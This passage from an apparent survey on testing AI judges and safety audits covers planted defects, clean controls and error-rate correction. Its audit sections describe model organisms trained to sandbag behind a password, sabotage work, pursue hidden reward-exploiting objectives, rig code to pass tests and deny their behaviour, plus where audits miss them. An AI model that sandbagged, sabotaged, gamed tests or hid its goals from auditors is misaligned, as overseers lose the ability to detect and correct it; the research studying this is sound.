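A tester can measure these accidental matches by using the clean parents. The same program would search the judge's complaints about each original diagram for the defect that the tester planted only in its mutant. Any match is a false catch, and subtracting the false-catch rate from the kill ratio gives a paired difference without further hand labels. This difference would not penalise wrong complaints that resemble none of the planted defects, so someone still has to read a sample of the complaints. Limiting every judge to the same number of complaints would also make the kill ratios easier to compare.

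Many complaints about the unmutated diagrams were valid, so they can't all be counted as false alarms. The originals contained real problems, or at least debatable choices. Even trained people found it hard to tell which complaints were valid. The two annotators of each complaint agreed on its label only 65% of the time before a further reviewer settled their disagreements.

Delcourt and colleagues also checked whether the kill ratio ranks judges in the same order as the human assessment. Across the six judges, the correlation between the kill ratio and the share of valid complaints was 0.624, and the two measures ranked the same judge higher in 11 of 15 pairs. They regard this as support for using mutation tests in preliminary comparisons, but the evidence is thin. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, and two random rankings would match on at least 11 pairs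 about 14% of the time. The two measures also reflect different errors, so even a perfect mutation test need not produce the same ranking as the human assessment.

### Faults in a paper's numbers

A judge can be right that a case is faulty and still miss the planted fault. He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, altered tables of results from two machine-learning papers. Each paper claims that a method satisfies a set of numerical comparisons, such as having higher accuracy than another method. Each of the 553 planted faults broke at least one comparison that had held. Some swapped two cells, and others changed a number by as little as the smallest unit shown in the table.

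Two judges running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, one with access to a calculator, checked the altered tables. He and colleagues compared the judges with their own program, ARATest, which applies the required comparisons as fixed rules. A method got credit for a catch only if it cited a comparison that the planted fault affected and gave the correct numbers.

| | ARATest | Judge | Judge with calculator |
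| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults caught | 553 (100%) | 342 (62%) | 319 (58%) |
| Planted faults missed, but a different violation found | 0 | 127 | 75 |
| Correct verdicts on 504 sets of evidence | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| False alarms on 19 valid controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is included because, for 265 of the faults, the unaltered table already violated another part of the same claim. If any correctly reported violation counted as a catch, the judges' detection rates would rise to 85% and 71%, but much of that increase could come from violations the judges would also have found in the original tables.

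In the third row, the judges' scores of 91% and 76% are both below the 96% that a judge would have scored by always reporting a violation, because 485 of the 504 sets of evidence violated the claim. When the judge without a calculator classified a claim as holding, it was right only 17 times out of 47.

None of the methods raised a false alarm on the 19 valid controls, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. He and colleagues also call the result weak evidence. The controls came from the same two papers, so they had little variety.

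ARATest's perfect detection rate was almost guaranteed, because the planted faults broke the same rules that the program applies. Its results on 243 unaltered claims from 33 sets of research records are more informative. It could decide only 40 of the claims, and it flagged eight of those. AI reviewers traced four flags to the original sources, and authors confirmed errors in two papers. The other four flags came from the structured records that software had prepared for ARATest. In one, the software had swapped two columns, and in two others it had turned a cautious claim into a strict one. Half of the flags were therefore false alarms about the research, a problem the 19 controls could not reveal because their tables already had the right structure.

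The calculator's apparent lack of benefit is probably an artefact. The judge called it for only 44 of the 504 sets of evidence, and 37 of those attempts ended because the next request exceeded a size limit. The judge's verdicts also varied more when it had the calculator. In five runs on each set, it gave the same verdict every time for 259 sets with the calculator and 396 without it.

### Safety judges and small samples

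The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues developed at the research organisation RAND, automates several such tests. In its defect tests, called label flips, a language model rewrites an answer so that the correct verdict reverses. Its neutral changes include extra blank lines and spaces, indentation, paraphrases, and longer versions with the same content. It also gives the judge identical copies of a case to measure random variation.

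Dev and colleagues tried it on benchmarks that included FORTRESS, which concerns misuse of AI, HarmBench, which concerns harmful content, and PERSUADE, a collection of school essays with grades from 1 to 6. The table averages four judges running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same case again | 83% | 68% | 38% |
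| Three formatting changes | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than wording changes do, except on FORTRESS. The essay results in the first row cast doubt on this. Scores after formatting changes were about the same as the score for simple repetition, and the score after paraphrasing was 22 points higher. Paraphrasing an essay should not make a judge more reliable than leaving it unchanged, so much of the difference probably comes from the small samples or the way the tests were scored. HarmBench provides better evidence of an effect, with formatting scores 6 to 18 points below the score for repetition. But each test had at most 16 cases, so even 18 points is fewer than three cases per judge.

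The scoring also mixes the judge's accuracy with its sensitivity to neutral changes, because Dev and colleagues compare its verdict on each changed copy with the expected label. A judge that makes the same mistake on the original and the reformatted copy therefore loses points in the formatting test, even though the formatting had no effect. Comparing each verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original would isolate the effect of the edit.

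The most worrying figure in the table is the 50% for label flips on FORTRESS, which is no better than chance when most verdicts are a yes or a no. Some of these errors could come from rewrites that failed to introduce the intended defect, although a second language model checked the rewrites and a human reviewer accepted them without changes.

For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, a language model edited 16 transcripts to break the grading rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Both sets contain traces of the model's editing. However, a reviewer had to correct 14 of the rubric-breaking transcripts, mainly because the model's safety training interfered with its edits, and only two of the others. Traces of human editing were therefore concentrated in the rubric-breaking set.

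| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

(Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 here because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted the score it recorded.)

Opus seems to miss more violations than the other judges, but the difference is only three transcripts. All the judges read the same 16 transcripts, so McNemar's test applies. Even in the most lopsided case, where GPT-4o caught three violations that Opus missed and Opus caught none that GPT-4o missed, the exact p-value would be 0.25, so no pattern of verdicts with these totals could show a reliable difference. Dev and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and suggest that cheaper models may judge as well as expensive ones. The data are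 compatible with that suggestion, but also with a large gap in either direction.

### Changing the rubric instead of the output

A judge's verdict also depends on the wording of its instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the recorded agent runs the same and changed the policy that tells the judge what counts as unsafe. Three kinds of rewrite preserved the policy's meaning. One changed the grammar, one replaced words with equivalents, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", and one moved exceptions to the start. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy, including its scope, its exceptions and the level of risk it allows.

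Weng and colleagues also ran each judge three times with the original policy to measure how often its verdicts flipped at random, and subtracted that rate. As a positive control, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change some verdicts from unsafe to safe.

| Judge | Random flips | Extra flips: grammar | Extra flips: words | Extra flips: exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient |
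| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4 mini flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewrite, but nearly all of those flips are within its random variation. Without the subtraction, it would look like the judge most sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no extra flips. The other three judges did react to equivalent wording, and just moving the exceptions changed 6% to 9% of their verdicts.

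In Weng and colleagues' results, the switch to a lenient policy flipped at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did for the same judge, and at least five times as many for every judge except Gemini. Of the 516 flips the switch caused across the five judges, 515 went in the expected direction. These results don't support the paper's claim that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. The extra flips from equivalent rewrites are still numerous enough to matter, since a change of six percentage points in a reported failure rate can easily exceed the difference between two systems.

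They also report that 18% to 43% of each judge's flips happened in clear-cut cases under equivalent wording, and they treat these flips as measurement failures. These shares include random flips. Clear-cut cases made up half of the main sample from the benchmark used for this analysis, and three of the five types of rewrite were equivalent, so about 30% of flips would fall into this category if they occurred at random. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 31%, which fits its lack of a measurable reaction to wording. DeepSeek's 43% is harder to attribute to chance.

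A flip can also improve a verdict. In one example, an agent correctly refuses an illegal request, and the judge labels the run unsafe under the original policy but safe after the policy's exceptions are moved. Weng and colleagues count this as a failure because the verdict changed, although the second verdict seems right. Determining which wording works better requires cases with known answers.

Gemini's average rate of extra flips under equivalent wording depends heavily on how malformed replies are treated. It was 7.6% excluding them, but 26.6% counting each one as a flip. Weng and colleagues report both figures, so readers can choose the one that matches how their own system handles malformed replies.

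Of the four smaller models, GPT-5.4 mini was the least sensitive to equivalent rewrites of the first policy but the most sensitive to rewrites of the second. Error rates therefore apply only to the combination of model and rubric tested, and a team that rewords its rubric should run the injected defects and clean controls again.

### Writing new tests for each criterion

Whether an edit is neutral depends on what a judge assesses, so a fixed list of edits can't have the same expected results for every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao point out, for example, that adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage.

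The SANE system uses a language-model agent to read a judge's instructions and design tests for that judge. For a toxicity judge, for example, it took a neutral passage about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence that belittled the residents' association without swear words. After this change, the toxicity score must not fall by more than a small allowance for random variation. A judge that gives every text the same score would pass this test, so SANE includes other requirements, including one on the range of scores a judge uses.

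Across five criteria, SANE produced 108 distinct kinds of test that suited the judge being tested, compared with seven from RAND's harness. SANE found weaknesses in judges for all five criteria, while the harness found none for professionalism or toxicity. Ludwick and Hsiao compared fully automatic versions of both systems, so the harness ran without its optional human review.

More tests help only if their results reflect how well the judges work. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 judge models on factual faithfulness by their SANE scores and by their performance on FaithBench, a benchmark with human labels. The rank correlation with FaithBench was 0.85 for SANE and 0.10 for the harness. With 11 models, the 95% interval for SANE's correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.96, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. This result supports ranking judges by synthetic tests more strongly than the diagram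 study does, but it covers only one of the five criteria.

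## Testing safety audits on models with known bad behaviour

To test a safety audit, researchers have to plant the fault in the model itself, rather than in a line of code, a recorded run or a table of results, as in the tests described so far. A safety audit, also called an alignment audit, is an investigation of a model for harmful tendencies its developer may not know about, such as deferring to users who are wrong or sabotaging certain kinds of work. Researchers train or instruct a copy of a model to have a known bad behaviour, then run the audit on both the altered copy, which has the injected defect, and the unmodified model, which is its clean parent.

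The argument for these tests is that rare behaviours have no other good source of known positives. Nobody has a large collection of models known to have learned deliberate sabotage in ordinary training, so anyone who wants to measure an audit's detection rate has to create models with that behaviour. The rate matters because developers rely on clean audits. In April 2026, Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview argued that the company's assessment would probably have detected the model if it had been coherently misaligned, which roughly means consistently pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a critique that accepts the report's conclusion about the model, largely on prior grounds, but calls much of the evidence for the assessment's reliability weak.

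### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded answers, then asked teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. That is a detection rate of 75% (95% interval 19% to 99%) on a single model.

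The exercise gives no false-alarm rate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used benign models to catch false alarms in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and they describe this as a difference from that exercise. Anthropic later built a second version of the model and confirmed that the objective had been implanted by checking that it carried over to new situations. It did not hold another auditing exercise, so there is no detection rate for the second version.

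### Ten behaviours measured against the plain model

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, ran their test on the unmodified model. Bloom is an Anthropic tool that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the user has described. Language models write suitable scenarios and play the other side of the conversation. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a score of 7 or more counts as an instance.

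To validate Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 to show one of ten behaviours, such as flattering users or defending the dignity of inanimate objects. Neither the judge nor the model playing the user could see the instructions. For each behaviour, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with the same model without the instructions, and repeated this three times. It measured clearly higher rates of the behaviour in the instructed model for nine of the ten behaviours.

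The exception was self-promotion. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found the plain model promotes itself about as often as the instructed one, so there was no difference to detect. The plain model wasn't a clean control for some of the other behaviours either. Bloom's summaries of the plain models' conversations mention concerning levels of emotional bonding in 40% of cases and a 42% rate of rigging code to pass its tests. Gupta and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by using Sonnet 3.7 for behaviours they knew Sonnet 4 had.

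These percentages could be real behaviour, false alarms by the judge, or a mixture. Suppose a judge flags 90% of an altered model's conversations and 40% of the plain model's. The difference is 50 percentage points whether the plain model misbehaves 40% of the time or never does, but the judge is much less accurate if it never does. Someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out which is true. Gupta and colleagues show the plain models' rates in a chart but don't turn them into a false-alarm rate.

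### Fifty-six models and ten guesses

Bloom's user says in advance which behaviour to measure, whereas an auditor usually has to discover it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes an agent that looks for any concerning behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations with a model. The agent uncovered seven of ten implanted behaviours. Gupta and colleagues took their ten from this earlier work, so having to discover the behaviour probably explains part of the gap between Bloom's nine and the agent's seven.

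AuditBench is a much larger test of discovery. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents about a fictional model that has it. The researchers then trained all 56 not to admit their behaviour. To confirm that each model had learned its behaviour, they ran it through 50 scenarios designed to bring the behaviour out. All 56 showed it more strongly than the unmodified Llama did.

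The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model graded at least one guess as correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when its only tool was ordinary conversation. The best of the 12 extra tools, which has the model continue many short pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%.

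Sheshadri and colleagues don't report running the agent on the unmodified Llama, so neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate. The format rules out a false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because an agent that must submit ten guesses can't answer that nothing is wrong. Ten guesses also give the agent ten chances of a lucky match, as the long lists of complaints did in the diagram study, and a guess such as "It flatters users" is reasonable for almost any chatbot.

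A small set of extra audits would fix much of this. The agent could audit the unmodified Llama 16 times, as it did each altered model, and the grader could compare each set of guesses with all 14 behaviours. Subtracting the resulting match rates from those of the altered models would give a paired difference for each behaviour.

### A control copy with nothing implanted

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new copies of Llama on the outputs of 14 of AuditBench's altered models. On average, the copies admitted the hidden behaviour more readily than the altered models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an auditor that hadn't been told what to look for, also did better on the copies. It read three of a model's answers to questions about itself, then either described a hidden behaviour or concluded there was none. With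 the prompt that drew the most admissions, it identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials on the copies and 38% on the altered models.

The copying itself could have caused the extra admissions. To check, Prasanna and colleagues trained another copy in the same way on the outputs of an ordinary model. This control is the equivalent of a harmless edit by the injecting tool.

They asked this control copy directly about hidden goals and had a judge check its answers for an admission of each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, the judge found admissions in at most 1.5% of answers at any stage of training. For the other two, seeking users' emotional attachment and self-promotion, the rate peaked at 16.5%. The unmodified Llama already had admission rates of 9% and 6.5% on these two. When pressed to name a goal, the unmodified Llama often makes one up about keeping users engaged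 or promoting its developer.

The judge knew which behaviour to look for, so these figures don't measure the false-alarm rate of an auditor that has to discover the behaviour. A team that validates its audit on named behaviours can't assume the same rate holds when the auditor can report anything.

### Blind games with benign models

In an auditing game, one team prepares several models, some altered and some benign, and another team has to tell which are which. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran one on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. Two of the five models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password made the sandbagging easy to confirm. Each of these two models had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and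 the difference had to be significant by McNemar's test on 100 samples. The benign models could score no more than five points below the models they came from, but the team preparing them could give them odd habits that might cause false alarms, such as switching languages.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three benign ones. In a second phase, when they could also train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Flagging every model would also have got two right, and flagging none would have got three. The benign models were designed to come close to sandbagging, so the result shouldn't be treated as an ordinary false-alarm rate. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate rates.

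The auditor did much better in Anthropic's own game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to hide the sabotage. To confirm that the training had worked, they gave the models new tasks and had a judge look for clear signs of sabotage. The judge found some in all three saboteurs and none in the two benign models. It also looked for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, and found some even in the benign models.

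The audit began with Petri, an Anthropic program that held about 2,100 probing conversations with the models. A human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Because only two benign models were tested, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 78%, even with no false alarms.

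Without the human, Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage by the other two, but the averages obscured this evidence because they covered thousands of conversations, many with unrelated misbehaviour.

One of the two benign models was the saboteurs' direct parent, and the other had extra training on harmless documents. Both misbehaved more than the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues note that, with that version as the comparison, the automated scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. I think this result would have been misleading, because the same comparison would probably have flagged the benign models too.

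### Whose miss is it?

An implanted behaviour may appear in only some conversations, whereas a planted error in a table is there every time a judge reads it. In the Bloom test, for instance, Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and 24% of its conversations fell in the high range in Bloom's summary. If each conversation has a 24% chance of showing a behaviour, an auditor who holds five conversations has a 25% chance of never seeing it, and one who holds ten has a 6% chance.

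An auditor also has to create the situation that triggers the bad behaviour. A model that treats only Anthropic researchers differently will seem normal to anyone who never claims to be one. Missing this behaviour counts against the audit, because choosing the conversations is part of the auditor's job, just as choosing inputs is part of writing a test suite. A judge that reads a fixed transcript doesn't choose the conversation.

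The miss belongs to the implant only if the model doesn't show the behaviour even when someone who knows about it sets up the right situation. That is why AuditBench's 50 scenarios per model are important. Another way to tell is to try a different audit on the same model. AuditBench has several examples, where the last column gives the result with the extra tool named:

| Behaviour | Runs that found it by conversation only | Runs that found it with an extra tool |
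| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri's conversations) |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri's conversations) |
| Sceptical of AI regulation, in one model | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (text completion) |

The model that is sceptical of regulation clearly has the behaviour, so the 15 misses in conversation were failures of the audit. The first row shows that extra evidence can also hurt an audit. Agents with access to Petri's conversations asked the model far fewer questions of their own and often followed up on Petri's suspicions instead.

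The results also depend on which model conducts the audit. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, several models took turns talking to a copy of Claude that had been instructed to become more and more peppy. With most of them, the copy's average score was about six points higher than the plain model's, but with GPT-5 the same instructions produced a gap of only one point.

### Altered models with other oddities

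Training a model to have one behaviour can change it in other ways, and an auditor may notice those side effects instead of the intended behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the 11,060 transcripts they checked, almost always in models that had received one of the two kinds of training against confessing. The cause was an error in the training data, which they corrected before retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments.

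Spotting this oddity wouldn't have counted as a success in AuditBench, because the agent has to name the implanted behaviour. But in a game where the auditor only has to say which models have been altered, the oddity alone would have been enough to identify them. Including a benign model with the same oddity would prevent that.

Side effects of training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines models from an earlier project that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The training had taught these models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and one of them gave no reasons when asked to explain its decision. An auditor who asked it for reasons would learn nothing, but only because the training had damaged its ability to converse. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with the same rules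 but a gentler method, the models recovered much of their general ability.

The models whose general ability improved most were also the ones whose rules became easier to recover with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 models from another project, where the technique's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Those models were made with different training methods, so damage to their general ability may not be what makes the technique less successful.

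They recommend comparing an altered model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning with the original's before using it in a test. They say the hidden-objective study and AuditBench reported only how strongly the target behaviour appeared. That seems to slightly understate AuditBench's checks, since Sheshadri and colleagues tested how well three retrained models followed instructions and found that they kept 95% of the original's performance.

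### Easier or harder to find than the real thing

The main objection to these tests is that implanted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. It may be easier because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while behaviour that develops gradually may be more spread out. Treutlein and colleagues add that some of their saboteurs' admissions may have been possible only because of how the models were trained. But implanted behaviour may also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so an auditor who reads its reasoning finds nothing. A model that works out such a strategy for itself might leave more evidence.

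*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* replies that variety can make up for a lack of realism. If a tool works on many different kinds of altered model, it is more likely to work on the next one. The post compares this to deciding whether to take a vaccine, where a person looks at clinical trial results instead of searching for a near-identical person who has had it. The comparison makes the tests look somewhat stronger than they are, because trial participants come from the same population as future patients, while researchers gave every model in these collections its behaviour.

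Using varied models does at least show how much the method of implanting affects the results. Averaged over all the tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that auditors should test their tools on many kinds of models, since nobody knows which group future models will resemble.

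## Correcting a reported failure rate for the detector's errors

A tester who knows both of a detector's error rates can work backwards from the reported failure rate to the true one. Solving the identity for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Medical papers usually write the same formula with sensitivity and specificity:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

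This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (Rosin, Cole and colleagues, 2022) credits them with popularising it.

Detector A, the invented monitor from the first worked example, reported a failure rate of 6.7% with a detection rate of 90% and a specificity of 95%:

(0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02

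The corrected rate of 2% is exactly right only because the example gives the detector's exact error rates. A real tester has to estimate those rates from a limited number of injected defects and clean controls.

### How much depends on the clean controls

Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate came from 5 flags on 100 clean controls. The exact 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. At a false-alarm rate of 1.6%, the corrected failure rate is nearly 6%. At 6.7%, it is zero, because false alarms would account for every flag, and at 11.3%, it is about −6%, which is impossible.

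The detection rate matters much less here because failures are so rare. If the detector caught 90 of 100 injected defects, the interval for its detection rate runs from 82% to 95%, but the corrected failure rate varies only between 1.9% and 2.2%.

### An interval for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three sources of uncertainty with the delta method, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate so that the variances simply add up:

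standard error = √(a + b + c) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

- a = reported rate × (1 − reported rate) ÷ number of monitored runs
- b = (1 − true rate)² × false-alarm rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ number of clean controls
- c = (true rate)² × detection rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ number of injected defects

With 1,000 monitored runs, 100 clean controls and 100 injected defects, detector A's standard error is 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval is 2% ± 5.3 points, or 0% to 7.3% after cutting off the negative part. The clean controls contribute 88% of the variance, so adding data elsewhere hardly helps:

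| Test | Margin around the 2% |
| --- | --- |
| As described | ±5.3 points |
| 1,000,000 monitored runs instead of 1,000 | ±4.9 points |
| 10,000 injected defects instead of 100 | ±5.3 points |
| 1,000 clean controls instead of 100 | ±2.4 points |

*Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) makes the same point about medical surveys. The interval for prevalence never shrinks to zero width, however many people the survey tests. When the disease is rare, estimating the test's specificity deserves the most effort.

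Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and then dividing the rest of the budget to make the interval as short as possible. For detector A, the formula would make about 97% of the test cases clean controls. A tester should probably include more injected defects than that, because a handful can't show which types of failure the detector misses.

The simple formula fails when the detector makes no errors in one arm of the test. Detector B, the other invented monitor, reported a failure rate of 2%. Suppose it caught 20 of 100 injected defects and flagged none of 100 clean controls. The corrected rate is 10%, and the formula gives an interval of 4% to 16%. But the detector's true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%, which is enough to produce the entire reported 2%. The interval leaves out this possibility because b is zero when the measured false-alarm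 rate is zero.

Lee and colleagues' full method adds one imaginary flag and one imaginary pass to each arm of the test, makes a similar adjustment to the monitored runs and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For detector B, it gives an interval of 0% to 17%, a much fairer summary of the evidence.

A bootstrap gives an interval without the algebra. The tester draws new samples, with replacement, from the monitored runs, the injected defects and the clean controls, calculates the corrected rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. But if none of 100 controls was flagged, every resample of them will also have zero flags, so the simple bootstrap also gives an interval that is too narrow when an error rate is at or near zero.

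*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles empty cells by drawing each rate from a probability distribution that allows for errors the test didn't catch. This correction reduced the difference between two arms of an experiment from 11.3 percentage points, as measured by an automatic scorer, to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. The paper concludes that the corrected figure can't support a headline claim.

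### Small denominators and impossible rates

The formula divides by Youden's J, which magnifies every error in the reported rate by a factor of about 1.2 for detector A and 5 for detector B. The correction also can't recover information that the detector's verdicts don't contain. The small judge in Mohammadi's support-desk test, for example, flagged 99% of faulty runs and 100% of clean ones, so its J is −0.01. Correcting a reported failure rate of 99.5% from this judge would give 50%, and correcting 99.8% would give 20%.

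Rosin and colleagues list three situations in which the estimate falls outside the range from 0% to 100%. The reported rate can be lower than the measured false-alarm rate, it can be higher than the measured detection rate, or J can be negative. The first happened in one of their examples, a survey of coronavirus antibodies among people without symptoms in North Carolina. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, but the tester should still report the original value, because it may be a sign that the detector raises fewer false alarms in use than in the test.

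A very small test can routinely produce impossible corrected rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge decided whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labelled items, so it could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates fell below zero, and the paper reported the uncorrected rates as its main result.

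If a detector reports no failures, the formula can only return zero or a negative number, but the report can still put an upper bound on the true rate. For example, if a detector is known to catch 20% of failures and flags none of 100 runs, the 95% upper bound on its reported rate is 3%, so the true rate is at most about 15%. If the detection rate could itself be zero, the report puts no upper bound on the true rate.

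### The ordering agent whose failures never reached the gate

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, encountered this problem with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They generated test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, each with five to nine customer messages in English or Mandarin. A language-model judge scored every conversation, and a separate pass-or-fail verdict, called the gate, determined whether it counted as a failure.

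To measure recall on real defects, a person read the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls. In the first batch, the reviewer found nine recurring problems, of which the automatic system had caught two, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate reported no failures, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Pooling the batches gives a recall of about 18%.

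The judge noticed much more than these figures reflect. In a later set of 220 conversations, the gate again reported no failures, but the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 were about order confirmation or cart contents. The judge's scoring form had no category for either, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice". Adding those categories alone wouldn't have changed the verdict, because the gate doesn't use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no response or breaks a fixed rule.

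Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and letting the judge's notes trigger a failure. The false-alarm rate should be measured first, because many of the notes could be wrong. The judge wrote notes on 57% of its conversations, whereas two people who independently read 80 conversations found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, though they may have missed some.

The zero report left nothing to correct, so Zhang and colleagues show what the Rogan–Gladen formula would do if a similar gate reported a failure rate of 10%:

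| Assumed specificity | Recall 18% | Recall 20% | Recall 22% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 95% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

They warn that these figures are only illustrative, partly because they never measured the specificity. The table stops at a specificity of 95%, and at 90% the formula would give a true failure rate of zero. Their conclusion that any nonzero rate from such a gate is an undercount therefore holds only if false alarms are rare.

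Zhang and colleagues also warn that the recall is a share of recurring problems, while the 10% is a share of conversations. If a problem occurs in 20 conversations and the gate catches it in one, the recall is 100% for problems and 5% for conversations. The test conversations also contained more of the difficult situations that the gate handles badly, so they expect a smaller undercount in ordinary use.

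### Correcting 65,704 comparisons

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) use the correction on a larger scale in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a study of scientific peer review. They wanted to know how often two reviewers of a paper raise the same criticism. The 82 papers in the study produced 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so they had GPT-5.4 judge whether the two criticisms in each pair were similar.

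They first compared the judge with human labels on 164 pairs. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs, a sensitivity of 0.871, and correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968. The correction is therefore

true share of similar pairs = (reported share − 0.032) ÷ 0.839

with any negative result set to zero. For the intervals, Kim and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole papers and also varies both error rates.

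After correction, criticisms from two different AI reviewers matched in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Reversing the correction gives the rates the judge originally reported, about 20.7% and 6.0%. The correction barely changes the AI rate but almost halves the human rate, which raises the ratio of AI to human matches from about 3.4 to about 6.

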